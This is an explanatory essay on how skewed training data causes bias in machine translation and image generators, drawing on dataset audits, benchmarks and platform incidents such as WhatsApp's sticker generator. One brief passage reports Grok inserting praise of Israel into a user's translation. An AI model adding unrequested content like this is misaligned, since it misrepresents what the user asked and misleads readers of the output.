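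Names missing from the training data cause trouble mainly when the alphabet changes. Koehn and Knowles sorted 100 unseen words by type, and 40 were names. A German-to-English system can often copy names unchanged, but a Burmese-to-English system has to respell them by sound, and pieces of a name may resemble other words, as happened with Xi Jinping's. Names remain difficult for newer systems. In *LQM* (Magdy, Alwajih and colleagues, 2026), native speakers marked 6,113 errors that six language models made when translating between English and seven Arabic dialects, and names accounted for 9.4% of them.

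The last route is through words that often appear together in the training text. The decoder's formula includes the words it has already written, so the word it writes after "Palestinian" depends partly on what followed "Palestinian" in that text. In the toy example, a lot of war news would raise the frequency of the hostile reading above five. Outside researchers suspected this kind of association in Instagram's "Palestinian terrorists" translation, but a study of other identity terms provides better evidence.

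### Measuring hallucinations and insults

Guerreiro and colleagues looked for two kinds of hallucination in translations of unaltered text. The first repeats a phrase over and over, which software can detect by counting. The second is fluent but detached from the original. To find the second kind, the researchers used ALTI+, which estimates how much each output word depended on the original sentence and how much on the output words before it. A very low contribution from the original is a warning sign of hallucination.

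The study tested translation between English and 32 other languages in both directions. In the low-resource pairs, the largest M2M model hallucinated in 11.2% of translations on average and the smallest in 15.2%. The median for the largest model was only 2.2%, so a few very bad pairs account for much of its average. In high-resource pairs, the largest model produced no hallucinations. Translation out of English was worse than translation into it.

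Toxic words appeared in more than one in eight of the Tamil hallucinations. Different models produced the same toxic sentences for unrelated source sentences, and when the researchers searched the web collections behind the training data, they found exact matches. These matches are unusually direct evidence that training data caused the harm, because they link a harmful output to the text that the model copied.

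In *Toxicity in Multilingual Machine Translation at Scale* (2022), Costa-jussà, Smith and colleagues studied toxicity added in translation. They used Meta's 200-language system to translate 472,991 English sentences into 164 languages. The sentences described people by traits such as disability, religion or age, as in "I am a disabled parent." None of the originals contained a word from the researchers' lists of insults and obscenities, but between 0% and 5% of the translations did, depending on the language. The rate was below 1% in all but 13 languages.

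The rates of toxic translation were 1.5% for terms about sexual orientation, 0.7% for gender and sex, and 0.4% for ability. In about three quarters of the toxic translations, the offensive word replaced the identity term. For example, "gangly" in "I'm a gangly child" was translated into Catalan as a word meaning "bastard".

Some of these errors were probably mistranslations of single words, and others were hallucinations. The researchers treated a word as a likely hallucination if the original sentence contributed less than 40% to it. By that rule, 54% of the toxic words were likely hallucinations, compared with 45% of the harmless ones. The difference is real but too small to show whether a particular toxic word was hallucinated.

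The 5% ceiling excludes languages that scored higher, which the researchers dropped because they judged the wordlists for them to be faulty. Native speakers then checked eight of the remaining lists. The Spanish list produced no false positives, but 36% of the Persian hits and 59% of those in simplified Chinese were harmless in context. Kannada and Burmese were not in the study because the software could not reliably separate their words. A list of obscenities would also miss "hurt them" and the false report of a politician's death, so a low rate of added toxicity does not mean that a system is safe.

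### Arabic dialects and Kannada in newer systems

Language models have improved translation considerably. *Alexandria* (El Mekki, Magdy and colleagues, 2026) compared three of them with Meta's older 200-language system on translation from English into nine Arabic dialects, and all three beat it in every dialect. One of them, Cohere's Command A, scored 25.3 to Meta's 18.6 for Palestinian Arabic and 18.6 to 9.8 for Moroccan Arabic, on a variant of BLEU that counts word pieces. Command A did better on sentences that shared more words with standard Arabic, as one would expect if formal text still dominates its training. In most dialects it did worse on sentences that included words in Latin letters, which people often use online.

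Translation into English is still easier than translation out of it. *Current state of LLMs for Arabic dialectal machine translation* (Jon, Bondok and Bojar, 2026) tested mostly 2024 and 2025 models on 16 varieties of Arabic. Most could produce good English, but many scored below 10 on BLEU when translating from English into Arabic, which usually means the translation is unusable.

But those low scores exaggerate the problem. The researchers had 100 Egyptian translations from each of four models checked by hand, and all four models scored between 93 and 96 out of 100 for accuracy, but between 36 and 99 for sounding Egyptian. Some models kept the meaning but wrote in the wrong kind of Arabic. Scores also depend heavily on the prompt. GPT-4.1-mini scored 5.4 for Palestinian Arabic when the prompt asked only for "Arabic", and 20.9 when it named the dialect. The researchers warn that the models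 may have seen the test sentences in training, which would make all the scores too high.

Alastruey and colleagues describe the same imbalance on a much larger scale. They estimate that Meta's newest system raises the number of languages a model can interpret well enough from about 200 to over 400. It can translate from all 1,600 languages with some success, but into only about 1,200. The earlier models they tested could often interpret a small language but not write it.

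This is good news for people whose Arabic posts are translated into English, but the translations still contain errors of meaning. In the Palestinian-to-English translations that Magdy and colleagues checked, 87% of the errors concerned meaning. Across all dialects and both translation directions, 6% of the errors involved an unknown word or dialect, 4% a confusion between varieties of Arabic, and 3% a hallucination. These percentages are shares of the errors, not of the sentences, and the material was television dialogue, so they don't show how often translations on a platform contain errors.

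Language models also make mistakes of their own. When Guerreiro and colleagues asked ChatGPT to translate sentences, it sometimes explained why it could not. Additions to an otherwise correct translation, like the praise of Israel that Grok put before a user's question, are more troublesome. *Fabricator or dynamic translator?* (2026) points out that such additions may be only partly detached from the original, which makes them harder to detect than a repeated phrase.

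The evidence on Kannada is weaker. MultiLingual's *Meta Apologizes After Faulty Translation Falsely Announces Indian Minister’s Death* attributes the error to the language's under-representation in AI training data, but gives no figures. Kannada probably is under-represented, since most Indian languages have little text online compared with English. But the false death notice was a translation into English, normally the easier direction, and it misidentified who had died. A shortage of Kannada text could cause that mistake, but so could an ordinary failure to work out the grammar of one sentence.

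### Which repairs help

The most obvious fix is to collect the missing text. In the Alexandria project, 55 people from 13 Arab countries spent six months translating English conversations into their own dialects and checking each other's work. They produced 107,000 turns of dialogue, far fewer than the millions of sentence pairs available for major languages.

Even a small amount of added training text helps if it matches the dialect, and the match matters more than the quantity. *The First Shared Task on Dialectal Arabic Machine Translation* (El Mekki, Elmadany and colleagues, 2026) reports on a competition that used this data but left Libyan and Sudanese Arabic out of the training set. One team gave its system some examples of those two dialects, and its average score over 13 varieties rose from 29.6 to 30.4. If the other eleven scores stayed the same, Libyan and Sudanese gained more than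 five points each on average. Another team added two older dialect collections, which improved its Libyan and Moroccan scores but lowered its overall score.

Another approach is to filter out bad examples. *No Language Left Behind* proposes discarding sentence pairs in which one side is much more toxic than the other, since an accurate translation should not add insults. The Tamil findings suggest that this would prevent some of the worst outputs. It would not correct a skewed association, however. Every sentence that pairs "Palestinian" with "terrorist" may be a correct translation of a real news report, so a filter for bad translations would keep it.

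Developers can also use one model to write training examples for another. *Multi-Hypothesis Distillation of Multilingual Neural Translation Models for Low-Resource Languages* (2025) trained small models on several machine translations of each sentence instead of one, which reduced hallucinations in most language pairs. The exception was English to Bambara, a West African language, because the model supplying the translations was very poor in that pair. Synthetic data is therefore least reliable for the languages with the least real training data. Guerreiro and colleagues also found that a model can pass on its flaws this way. SMaLL100, a small model trained with the help of the largest M2M model, reproduced some of the larger model's toxic sentences word for word.

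SMaLL100 nevertheless hallucinated in only 2.4% of low-resource translations, compared with 11.2% for the model it learned from. Its developers used the same number of sentence pairs for every translation direction, so that the big languages did not dominate, and gave it a much smaller decoder. Guerreiro and colleagues think both choices helped, and that the smaller decoder did so by making the model rely more on the original sentence. But its translations were not necessarily better overall, because a system can stay close to the original and still mistranslate it.

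Other repairs act on the output and leave the training data unchanged. A system can write many candidate translations and choose the one that agrees best with the rest. In the Arabic competition, one team gained about a point by choosing among 48 candidates. This removes errors that appear in only a few candidates, but not errors that most of them share. If "hurt them" has a probability of 5/7, most of the candidates will contain it, and the system will choose it over the greeting. A second system helps more if it learned from different data. Guerreiro and colleagues found that M2M models rarely corrected one another's detached hallucinations, while models from outside the family often produced a much better translation.

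A toxicity check compares the output with the original and intervenes when an insult appears in the output but not in the original. *Added Toxicity Mitigation at Inference Time for Multimodal and Massively Multilingual Translation* (Costa-jussà, Dale and colleagues, 2023) reports that this method removed between 25% and 95% of added toxicity, depending on the material, without lowering translation quality. Meta's newer toxicity classifier, OmniTOX, covers 1,600 languages. In a test on 30 of them, it ranked a random toxic sentence above a random harmless one about 86% of the time. Such a check should have caught the obscenity in Xi Jinping's name. Like the wordlists, it would probably have missed "hurt them", and it could not have helped with the Burmese call to kill, because that translation removed toxicity instead of adding it.

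The remaining option is to show no translation when the system is uncertain. A platform could hold back any translation with a probability below 80%, which would stop "hurt them" at 71%. But if "hurt them" were 20 times as common as the greeting instead of five, its probability would be 20/22, or 91%, and the platform would show it. A stronger skew raises the probability the model gives to the wrong translation, so that probability is a poor guide to which translations to hold back when the training text is heavily skewed.

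Measuring how much the output depends on the original is better, but still crude in practice. Costa-jussà and colleagues combined low dependence on the original with a second warning sign, that a term's translation kept changing when the rest of the sentence changed slightly. Withholding every translation with both signs would have blocked 11% of all output and caught only 22% of the toxic output.

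A platform can also refuse by rule to translate a language, as Facebook did with Burmese in 2018. Readers lose much less if the rule covers only particular phrases or dialects. According to the commenter on Language Log, Facebook eventually stopped translating the Hebrew holiday greeting. Refusing is most justified when the training data covers a dialect poorly and the text could be misread as a threat. The 2017 caption probably met both conditions.

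## Why do image generators draw stereotypes?

Skewed training text harms a translation most when the original sentence gives little guidance. Image generators almost always have little guidance, because a prompt leaves most of the picture open. Someone who types "a man with his car" has not mentioned the man's age, his skin colour, the street or the condition of the paintwork. A picture has to show these details, although a written story could leave them out. Bianchi, Kalluri and colleagues (2022), in *Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale*, give this as one reason why stereotypes are so hard to remove from image generators. The model has to fill in every detail the user left out, and it tends to use what was common in its training data.

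### How a prompt becomes a picture

Stable Diffusion, an openly available family of image generators, learned from the LAION datasets of web pictures and their alt text. Much of the research concerns it because outsiders can examine both its training pictures and its output. *Multimodal datasets* (Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe, 2021) reports that LAION's makers built LAION-400M, the forerunner of LAION-5B, by discarding every pair with a CLIP matching score below 0.3, which left 413.9 million. The score measures only whether the words fit the picture, so a photograph of armed men captioned with their nationality can pass as easily as one of the same men eating lunch.

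Further filters can shift the balance again. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (2026) examined a model that developers use to rate LAION's pictures for beauty and select the better-looking ones. Pictures whose captions mention women were more likely to get a high score, while those whose captions mention men or LGBTQ+ people were less likely to. *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference* (2026) warns that simple audits of such models with artificial test pictures can get both the size and the direction of the bias wrong. That objection doesn't apply to the finding about women, which is based on real pictures, but the finding may partly reflect the kinds of photograph whose captions mention women rather than the women themselves.

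Even a filter with a good purpose can have this effect. *Stable Bias* (Luccioni, Akiki and colleagues, 2023) recounts that OpenAI removed explicit pictures from the training data of its generator DALL·E 2 and found that this made bias worse. Presumably many of the explicit pictures showed women, so the filter left a larger share of men.

An image generator is usually a diffusion model. To train one, developers add random noise to each picture in many small steps until nothing recognisable remains. A neural network receives the noisy picture with its caption and learns to predict the noise. To draw something new, the software starts from pure noise, removes part of the noise the network predicts, and repeats. *How I Met Your Bias* (Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues, 2025) reports that the original method took about a thousand steps, but later ones need as few as 20.

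A diffusion model starts from random noise, so the same prompt produces a different picture each time. If its training data has a 70/30 split between two groups, the model could in principle keep that split and draw the smaller group in 30 of every 100 pictures, whereas a translation system that always outputs the most likely wording turns 70/30 into 100/0.

In practice, most developers add guidance, which makes the picture follow the prompt more closely. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, introduced the usual method. During training, the software replaces the caption with a blank in some randomly chosen examples, so the network learns to predict noise both with and without a caption. When it draws, it makes both predictions and combines them. *A Review on Generative AI For Text-To-Image and Image-To-Image Generation* (2025) gives the formula in this form, apart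 from the choice of letters:

ε̂ = ε(x,∅) + w[ε(x,c) − ε(x,∅)]

Here x is the noisy picture so far, c is the prompt and ∅ is the blank prompt. ε(x,∅) is the noise the network predicts without a prompt, based only on what pictures in general look like, and ε(x,c) is the noise it predicts with the prompt. The difference in the brackets is the change the prompt makes, and the guidance weight w sets how strongly that change counts. The software uses the combined prediction, ε̂, to remove noise from the picture.

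A guidance weight of 0 ignores the prompt, and a weight of 1 uses the ordinary prediction with the prompt. A higher weight goes past that prediction, moving the picture further from pictures in general and towards whatever distinguishes pictures with that caption. *Generative Models* (2026), a survey of the field, explains that stronger guidance improves the match with the prompt but reduces variety.

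### How guidance can exaggerate a pattern

Suppose that men and women are equally common in the training pictures overall, but that 70% of the pictures captioned "pilot" show men. Each noise prediction amounts to a direction in which to change the picture to make it more probable, and adding such directions corresponds to multiplying probabilities. In the ideal case, each group's share of the guided pictures is therefore proportional to:

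overall share × (share for this caption ÷ overall share)^w

Doubling the weight from 1 to 2 gives:

- men: 0.5 × (0.7 ÷ 0.5)² = 0.98
- women: 0.5 × (0.3 ÷ 0.5)² = 0.18

Men then appear in 0.98/(0.98 + 0.18), or about 84%, of the pictures and women in 16%. At a weight of 3, the split would be 93% to 7%. The training data doesn't change, so the extra bias comes entirely from how the software uses it.

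Guidance doesn't always favour the majority. If men made up 80% of the people in all the training pictures but only 70% of the pilots, the word "pilot" would make a woman more likely than usual, and guidance would exaggerate that effect. Doubling the weight would reduce men's share of the generated pilots to about 58%.

Real samplers, the procedures that turn noise into a picture, follow this calculation only roughly. The network's predictions are imperfect, the software takes a limited number of steps, and combining predictions at every level of noise is not quite the same as multiplying the final probabilities. Roos and colleagues studied the guidance weight, the number of steps and the amount of noise added during sampling. They expected stronger guidance to increase bias, because it tends to steer pictures towards the average member of a category. They experimented with small datasets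 that had strong built-in correlations, and with Stable Diffusion, and found that sampling settings can increase or reduce a trained model's bias, so two companies could get differently biased pictures from the same model.

### Where the unstated details come from

A model can draw stereotypes without exaggerating the patterns in its training data. If nine in ten captioned pictures of a front door show an American one, a model that reproduces that proportion will draw an American door nine times in ten.

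Bianchi and colleagues tested such defaults by asking Stable Diffusion for household objects, first with no location and then "in North America", "in Asia" or "in Africa". The pictures with no location were closest to the North American version for 99% of front doors, 96% of kitchens and all of the backyards. They measured similarity with CLIP, which was also trained on web data, so the percentages may not be exact. But a North American default is unsurprising in a model trained on English captions. Most of the world's front doors are outside North America, but the model's default depends on how often each kind appears in its training data.

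Captions add another skew because people tend to mention what seems unusual and leave out what seems normal. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, found that captions stated the gender of 68% of female mechanics in LAION pictures but only 30% of male ones. Nationality probably works similarly. A family photograph from Baghdad is more likely to be captioned "Dad's birthday" than "an Iraqi man", while a news agency's caption for a photograph of a fighter will usually include where he comes from. An image generator can then learn to associate the word "Iraqi" with war even if most photographs of Iraqis have nothing to do with war.

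Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) provide the best evidence of such ties in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*. They used software to find and label nearly 200 million people in the dataset's pictures, then selected the pictures whose captions contained any of 63 crime-related words. In these pictures, the share of people who looked Middle Eastern was about three times its usual level (up 206%), and the share who looked Black was 51% higher than usual. The shares who looked White or East Asian were both 22% lower.

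The researchers also had a model describe each person and looked for the topics most typical of each group. These included "firearms/weapons" and "military" for Middle Eastern men, and ice hockey, ageing and management for White men. The method is noisy, since "hardware modding" came up for Middle Eastern women. The labels are also uncertain, because race is hard to judge from a photograph. In a check of 648 pictures, two human annotators agreed only moderately with each other, and the software agreed with them about as well.

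Still, the crime-word result is too large to dismiss as labelling noise, and it is consistent with Stable Diffusion's images. Bianchi and colleagues show that the prompt "an Iraqi man" could produce scenes of war and "an Ethiopian man" often produced people who looked malnourished, though they give examples instead of counts. A similar association may also explain why WhatsApp's image generator drew armed Palestinian children. However, the LAION figures cover everyone a classifier labelled Middle Eastern, not just Palestinians, and Meta's training pictures may differ from LAION's.

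Asking for the opposite of a stereotype does not always help. When Bianchi and colleagues requested "a white poor person", most of the pictures still showed people with dark skin, sometimes with blue eyes added. A request for an African man and his mansion produced a simple hut or a broken-down building, although a Google image search could find real examples.

### What happened when LAION grew

The 2021 audit by Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe began with a search page for LAION-400M. Harmless queries such as "Asian", "Indian" and "Nigerian" returned pictures that plainly came from pornographic websites. The researchers then searched the captions and web addresses for sexual terms, and found them in 34% of the 34,516 entries containing "Desi", a word for people of South Asian origin, and in 28% of the 37,769 containing "Latina".

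These percentages may be too high. The list of sexual terms included "hot" and "adult", and if the search matched parts of words, "photo" would have counted because it contains "hot". The dataset's warning label marked only 164 of the 11,782 "Desi" entries as unsafe. The researchers saw this as a sign that the label was unreliable, but it could also mean that their word list was too broad. Still, the search results clearly show that the dataset linked ordinary words for women and ethnic groups to pornography.

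More data does not always dilute such problems, although some developers hoped it would. *Into the LAION's Den* (Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues, 2023) compared LAION-400M with the English part of LAION-5B, which is more than five times as large. Software that detects hateful, targeted or aggressive language flagged 0.298% of 3.2 million captions from the smaller dataset and 0.344% of 12.8 million from the larger one.

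The rate of hateful text is about 15% higher in the larger dataset. The paper's headline figure of 12% is deliberately cautious because it compares the lowest plausible rate for the larger dataset with the highest for the smaller one. The increase is real but modest, and dataset size may not be the cause. LAION had also lowered the CLIP cut-off from 0.30 to 0.28, which let worse matches between images and text into the larger dataset. The comparison shows that adding data did not reduce the share of hateful text, but it does not show that larger datasets must be worse.

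*On Hate Scaling Laws For Data-Swamps* (2023) found a much bigger change in a related experiment, in which CLIP-type models matched portrait photographs to one of eight labels, including "human being" and "criminal". The average score for "criminal" on Black men's faces was 0.22 for the model trained on 400 million image-text pairs and 0.65 for the one trained on two billion. These models label pictures rather than draw them, but Stable Diffusion uses the text half of a CLIP model to turn prompts into numbers, so an association learned there can affect the drawing. *Stable Diffusion Exposed* (2023) compared neutral prompts with masculine and feminine versions in three releases of the generator and found gender bias in those numbers before any drawing began.

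### Do the models exaggerate their data?

Early studies of occupations seemed to show that image generators draw stereotypes. Bianchi and colleagues had Stable Diffusion draw 100 faces for each of ten occupations and used CLIP to classify them. CLIP classed 99% of the software developers as white, compared with 56% of actual software developers in the United States, and every nurse, housekeeper and flight attendant as female. Luccioni and colleagues covered 146 occupations and used captioning software to describe the generated pictures. Where a description mentioned gender, the person was a woman in 38% of cases for Stable Diffusion 1.4, 33% for version 2 and 20% for DALL·E 2. Women's average share of these occupations in US labour statistics was 47%.

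These results compare the pictures with American workplaces, so they don't show whether the model copied an imbalance in its training data or exaggerated it. Roos and colleagues point out this limitation in the Bianchi study. Exaggeration would call for changes to the model or its settings, while copying would call for changes to the data.

Seshadri and colleagues compared generated pictures of people in 62 occupations with training pictures whose captions named the same occupations. For each occupation, they generated 500 pictures from each of four prompts, such as "A photo of the face of an engineer". They measured amplification as the increase in distance from an even split between men and women. If women appeared in 25% of the training pictures and 10% of the generated ones, the distance grew from 25 to 40 points, an amplification of 15 points.

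The average depended greatly on which captions they used, as these figures for Stable Diffusion 1.4 show.

| Comparison | Amplification (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Random captions naming the occupation | 12.57 |
| Only captions that don't state gender | 8.66 |
| Only captions most similar to the prompts | 6.76 |
| Similar captions that don't state gender | 4.35 |
| Training captions used as the prompts | 0.68 |

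Differences between training captions and users' prompts explain part of the drop. Captions like "young female mechanic" bring many women into the training pictures for "mechanic", but a user who types only "mechanic" gets something closer to the pictures whose captions don't mention gender. Women appeared in 25% of all the training pictures for "engineer", but in only 10% of those whose captions didn't mention gender, the same share as in the generated pictures. Some words also meant different things in the training captions and the generated pictures. "President" in a caption could be the head of a business association, but the model usually drew a head of state.

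Most of the apparent amplification therefore came from comparing prompts with training captions that differed from them. With the best-matched captions, amplification was still 8.72 points for the prompt "A portrait photo of", and it averaged 2.05 points when the study used training captions without a stated gender as prompts. The study left out occupations that leaned towards one sex in the training data and the other in the output, and it covered only gender and only English.

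It makes little difference to users whether women were missing from the relevant training pictures or were lost later, but developers can act on the finding. Seshadri and colleagues suggest rewriting training captions to resemble what people type. Captions mention gender mainly when it is unusual. If that changed, a prompt that said only "mechanic" would draw on more of the women already in the data.

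Girrbach and colleagues examined the same link across thousands of words for people, such as "sailor" and "homeowner". For each word, they compared the share of women in LAION-400M pictures with the share in 100 pictures generated by Stable Diffusion. A straight-line fit explained 64% of the variation between words for version 1.1 and 63% for version 1.4. When they included several CLIP models, they put the figure at 60–70%. Simple counts of how often words and genders appear together therefore predict most of the pattern.

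This is compatible with the findings on amplification but doesn't confirm them, because the fit can be good whether the generator exaggerates imbalances a lot or not at all. If three occupations had 45%, 40% and 35% women in the data and 40%, 30% and 20% in the output, the fit would be perfect even though every imbalance had doubled. The fit alone also can't establish the cause, since the text encoder learned from other web data that probably contains similar associations. The results for race were inconclusive because too few captions paired the tested words with people who weren't white. The best numerical evidence linking training data to image bias is therefore about gender, although the platforms' worst failures have involved nationality and ethnicity.

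### What current generators draw

The models in these studies date from 2022, and researchers can still trace the images they produce back to public data. Companies reveal much less about the training data of today's commercial generators, so the newer evidence comes almost entirely from the images those generators produce.

In January 2026, Balestri (*Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*) tested Google's Gemini Flash 2.5 Image and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 with four phrases that many people would treat as equivalent. Each model drew 400 pictures for each phrase. Classification software labelled 96% of the 3,200 people as white, and none of Gemini's 1,600 as Black. The share classed as women differed sharply between the two models, as this table shows.

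| Prompt | GPT Image 1.5 | Gemini Flash 2.5 Image |
|---|---|---|
| "a human being" | 0.8% | 86.5% |
| "a person" | 36.2% | 99.0% |
| "an individual" | 8.0% | 89.8% |
| "someone" | 72.5% | 99.5% |

The racial figure may be somewhat too high. Nearly 90% of GPT's faces had pale or fair skin, but Gemini's were noticeably darker. The software may have labelled some ambiguous faces as white, and make-up and warm lighting also affect the measurement. These doubts don't apply to the gap between 0.8% and 86.5%.

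This gap is hard to explain by what is most common on the web. Men make up 42% of the people detected in LAION-400M and women 35%, so if the companies' own web data is similar, both models should have drawn mostly men. Something else must have pushed Gemini the other way, such as a different selection of pictures or later training on pictures that people preferred. Those preferred pictures are also training data, but their bias comes from the people who chose them.

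The largest recent audit suggests that users' preferences also shape the pictures. *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias* (Alvero, Dennison and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 generators released between 2022 and 2026, including GPT Image 2, Nano Banana Pro and Midjourney v8. The prompts combined 14 racial, ethnic and national labels with two sexes and eight occupations, and never mentioned looks. The 550 American raters found faces from each of the 23 generators that had enough rated pictures more attractive than photographs of real people. The researchers had expected this because developers tune generators towards pictures that users like.

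On three automated measures of attractiveness, the faces the generators drew for "Black", "Ethiopian" and "Nigerian" scored lowest, with "Nigerian" last each time. The measures might favour white faces, so the researchers also applied them to photographs of real people. On one measure, the gap between White and Black faces was 0.23 standard deviations in the photographs and 0.61 in the generated pictures. On another, it was 0.38 in the photographs and 0.74 in the generated pictures. A biased measure alone would not explain why the gap is larger in the generated pictures. But the photographs are not the generators' training data, so the larger gap doesn't show amplification in Seshadri's sense either.

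National labels had a separate effect. "Nigerian" faces scored below "Black" ones, "Mexican" below "Hispanic/Latino" and "Indian" below "South Asian", so the generators had learned to associate these nationalities with more than skin colour.

Newer models are not reliably fairer. Gupta and Brown (2026), in *Newer Is Not Fairer*, used four generations of Stable Diffusion to generate 8,000 pictures of people in 20 occupations. On average, women's share of the pictures was 20 to 46 percentage points below their share of the US workforce. The bias grew from version 1.5 to the later SDXL, then partly receded in Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. The pictures of scientists were 82–99% male, although women make up 48% of scientists in the US figures. A small comparison on five occupations suggested that OpenAI's GPT-image-1 was only slightly less biased.

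*BiasIG* (2026) reports different results for some of the same models. It tested eight open generators and found that all but Stable Diffusion 1.5 were fairly balanced between the sexes but did badly on racial diversity. It ranks SDXL among the better models for gender, while the other study ranks it the worst of four, probably because the two used different prompts and measures. *BiasIG* also found that the models' errors leaned towards particular stereotypes rather than just leaving groups out. The paper takes this as evidence that scarce data is not the only cause of bias, and a skewed association would produce that pattern.

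### Prompts in other languages

Most generators don't advertise support for languages other than English, according to *SoS* (2026). The Stable Diffusion versions that Seshadri and colleagues studied were trained only on the English part of LAION-5B. A prompt in another language may therefore guide the model only weakly, as an unfamiliar dialect does in translation, and leave more of the picture to the model's defaults.

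The language of a prompt can also change the picture in ways the user didn't intend. *SoS*, short for "surface over semantics", tests whether generators follow the wording of a prompt at the expense of its meaning. For instance, a request in Japanese for a Mexican teacher might produce someone who looks Japanese. The researchers wrote prompts about people from 171 cultures, had native speakers translate them from English into 13 languages, and gave them to seven generators. They used the same starting noise so that differences between the pictures would come from the prompts.

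Grammar can supply a gender the user never intended. The French word for a sentry, *une sentinelle*, is feminine even when the sentry is a man. *Beyond Content* (2025) used sentences in French, German, Spanish, Italian and Russian in which the noun's grammatical gender was the only clue to the person's sex, and found that it influenced who appeared in the picture. In captions about real people, a feminine noun is good evidence that the person is a woman, so a model can learn that association from them, but the association is unreliable for words like *sentinelle*.

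*BAFIS* (Klassert, Ulges and Fu, 2026) examined occupational stereotypes and the effect of language in five image generators, including Midjourney v6.1, DALL·E 3 and FLUX.1-dev. It found systematic gender and ethnic biases. Users' judgements of the pictures agreed only partly with the standard bias scores, so a generator can score better while its pictures still look stereotyped to the people using it.

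## What biased images have platforms' own tools made, and what did the corrections do?

### Armed children in WhatsApp stickers

In November 2023, the Guardian reported that WhatsApp's AI sticker generator returned images of a gun or a boy holding one for the prompts "Palestinian", "Palestine" and "Muslim boy Palestinian". The newspaper confirmed this through screenshots and its own tests. The prompt "Israeli boy" produced children playing soccer and reading, and "Israel army" produced soldiers smiling and praying, according to the summary in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Meta faces allegations of racism against Palestinians over WhatsApp's AI sticker generator*.

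The army result is the hardest to excuse because the tool drew the soldiers at prayer and the boy with a gun, although weapons are relevant to a request for an army and not to a request for a boy. The prompts for boys were not perfectly matched, since "Muslim boy Palestinian" names a religion and "Israeli boy" doesn't. But "Palestinian" and "Palestine" produced guns without the word "Muslim".

According to the OECD register, people inside Meta had already raised the problem, and the company was working on it. Meta also had a month's warning that the tool readily drew weapons. OECD's *Meta's AI Sticker Tool Generates Offensive and Inappropriate Content Across Platforms* collects press reports from the first week of October 2023, when users were sharing stickers of Mickey Mouse with a machine gun, the Pope with a rifle and child soldiers. Axios' *Meta AI creates ahistorical images, like Google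 Gemini* (2024) recounts that a Meta spokesman, Andy Stone, replied at the time that the company would keep improving the features as more people sent feedback. The November pictures were a worse failure because the Palestinian prompts were ordinary, whereas the October users were mostly trying to get something outrageous.

Different users got different results in November, as expected from a generator that starts each picture from random noise. The screenshots show that the tool could draw armed children for these words, but not how often it did, because people who got harmless stickers had no reason to post them. If 1,000 people had tried the word and 1% had got a sticker with a gun, the public would have seen ten alarming screenshots and none of the 990 harmless stickers.

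Repeating a test helps, but a handful of tries isn't enough. Suppose a reporter tried each of two prompts ten times and got three images with a gun for a Palestinian boy and none for an Israeli boy. Chance alone could explain that difference, because at the usual 95% confidence level the true rate could be anything from about 7% to 65% for the first prompt and as high as 31% for the second. If the reporter instead got 30 images with a gun in 100 tries for the first prompt and none in 100 for the second, chance would be a very unlikely explanation.

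The stickers of armed children would be unacceptable even if they were rare, because a sticker of a boy should never include a gun. Other stereotypes are objectionable only because of how often they appear.

### Dollar signs, turbans and matching couples

In August 2024 the same WhatsApp tool returned a man holding a dollar sign for the word "Jew". Jewish Insider's *WhatsApp's AI-powered sticker generator advances antisemitic stereotypes* reported that his skin colour and clothes changed with each attempt but the dollar sign stayed. "Christian" and "Muslim" returned no negative stereotypes. The repeated results are better evidence than a single screenshot, because a symbol that stays when random noise changes the rest of the image suggests a very strong association between the word and money. Meta apologised and said it had fixed the problem as soon as it identified it.

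The association may have come from text rather than pictures. Jewish Insider reports that Llama 3, one of Meta's language models, powered the stickers. If Llama expanded "Jew" into a longer description before an image model drew it, the dollar sign could have come from Llama's training text. Nobody outside Meta could tell whether the source was text or pictures, and each would need a different fix.

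That year the news site TechCrunch asked Meta's chatbot for pictures of "Indian men", and three to four out of every five men wore turbans. TechRadar's *Generative AI bias may be far worse than we thought* compares this with the Sikh share of Delhi's population, about 3.4% in the 2011 census. The comparison is loose, since Delhi is not India and Sikhs are not the only Indians who wear turbans, but the gap is far too wide for that to matter. Any one of these pictures is a reasonable image of an Indian man, so the bias is visible only when the pictures are counted.

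Meta's image generator had a different fault with mixed couples, drawing people other than those the user specified. Sato's *Meta’s AI image generator can’t imagine an Asian man with a white woman* describes dozens of attempts in April 2024 to get an Asian person beside a white partner or friend, which produced only one accurate picture. CNN then ran its own tests, which Thorbecke reports in *Meta’s AI image generator really struggles with the concept of interracial couples*. The table combines results from both.

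| Request | Picture | Tester |
|---|---|---|
| Asian man, white wife | Two Asian people | Sato, Thorbecke |
| Black woman, white husband | Two Black people | Thorbecke |
| Asian woman, Black friend | Two Asian women | Sato |
| Black woman, Asian friend | Two Black women | Thorbecke |
| Asian woman, African American friend | As requested | Sato |
| Black Jewish man, Asian wife | As requested | Thorbecke |

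In each failure, the tool gave both people the race named first in the request. This wasn't limited to requests with the word "white", since it also happened with Black and Asian friends. The tool may have applied one description to everyone in the picture, which would be as much a weakness in following prompts as a prejudice learned from data. Asking for a white woman with an Asian husband, in that order, would have helped separate these explanations, but neither article reports that test.

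Other details in Sato's pictures look more like ordinary stereotypes. "Asian" women were always young, pale and East Asian in appearance, while several of the men were old. The tool also gave South Asian women something like a bindi and a sari without being asked to.

Thorbecke notes that about 19% of married opposite-sex couples in the United States were interracial in 2022, so users were not asking for anything unusual. Meta referred CNN to an older blog post, where the company said it was taking steps to reduce bias and that feedback would help.

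### Pictures that nobody requested

In February 2026, Finji, the small company that published the video game *Tunic*, said that TikTok had used generative AI to alter Finji's advertisements without permission. Followers of Finji's TikTok account had alerted the company, according to Engadget's *Tunic publisher claims TikTok ran 'racist, sexist' AI ads*. PC Gamer reports that one altered advertisement turned the lead character of Finji's next game, a Black woman, into a sexualised racist caricature.

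TikTok's advertising support first told Finji that it saw no sign of AI-generated material. It later pointed to an initiative involving catalogue advertisements and offered an opt-out, but did not guarantee approval. Outlook Respawn's *Finji Alleges TikTok Ran Racist GenAI Ads Without Consent* (2026) reports that, according to support screenshots, Finji had switched off both of TikTok's automatic AI options. Most of this comes from Finji, though the games site IGN saw the screenshots and at least one altered picture.

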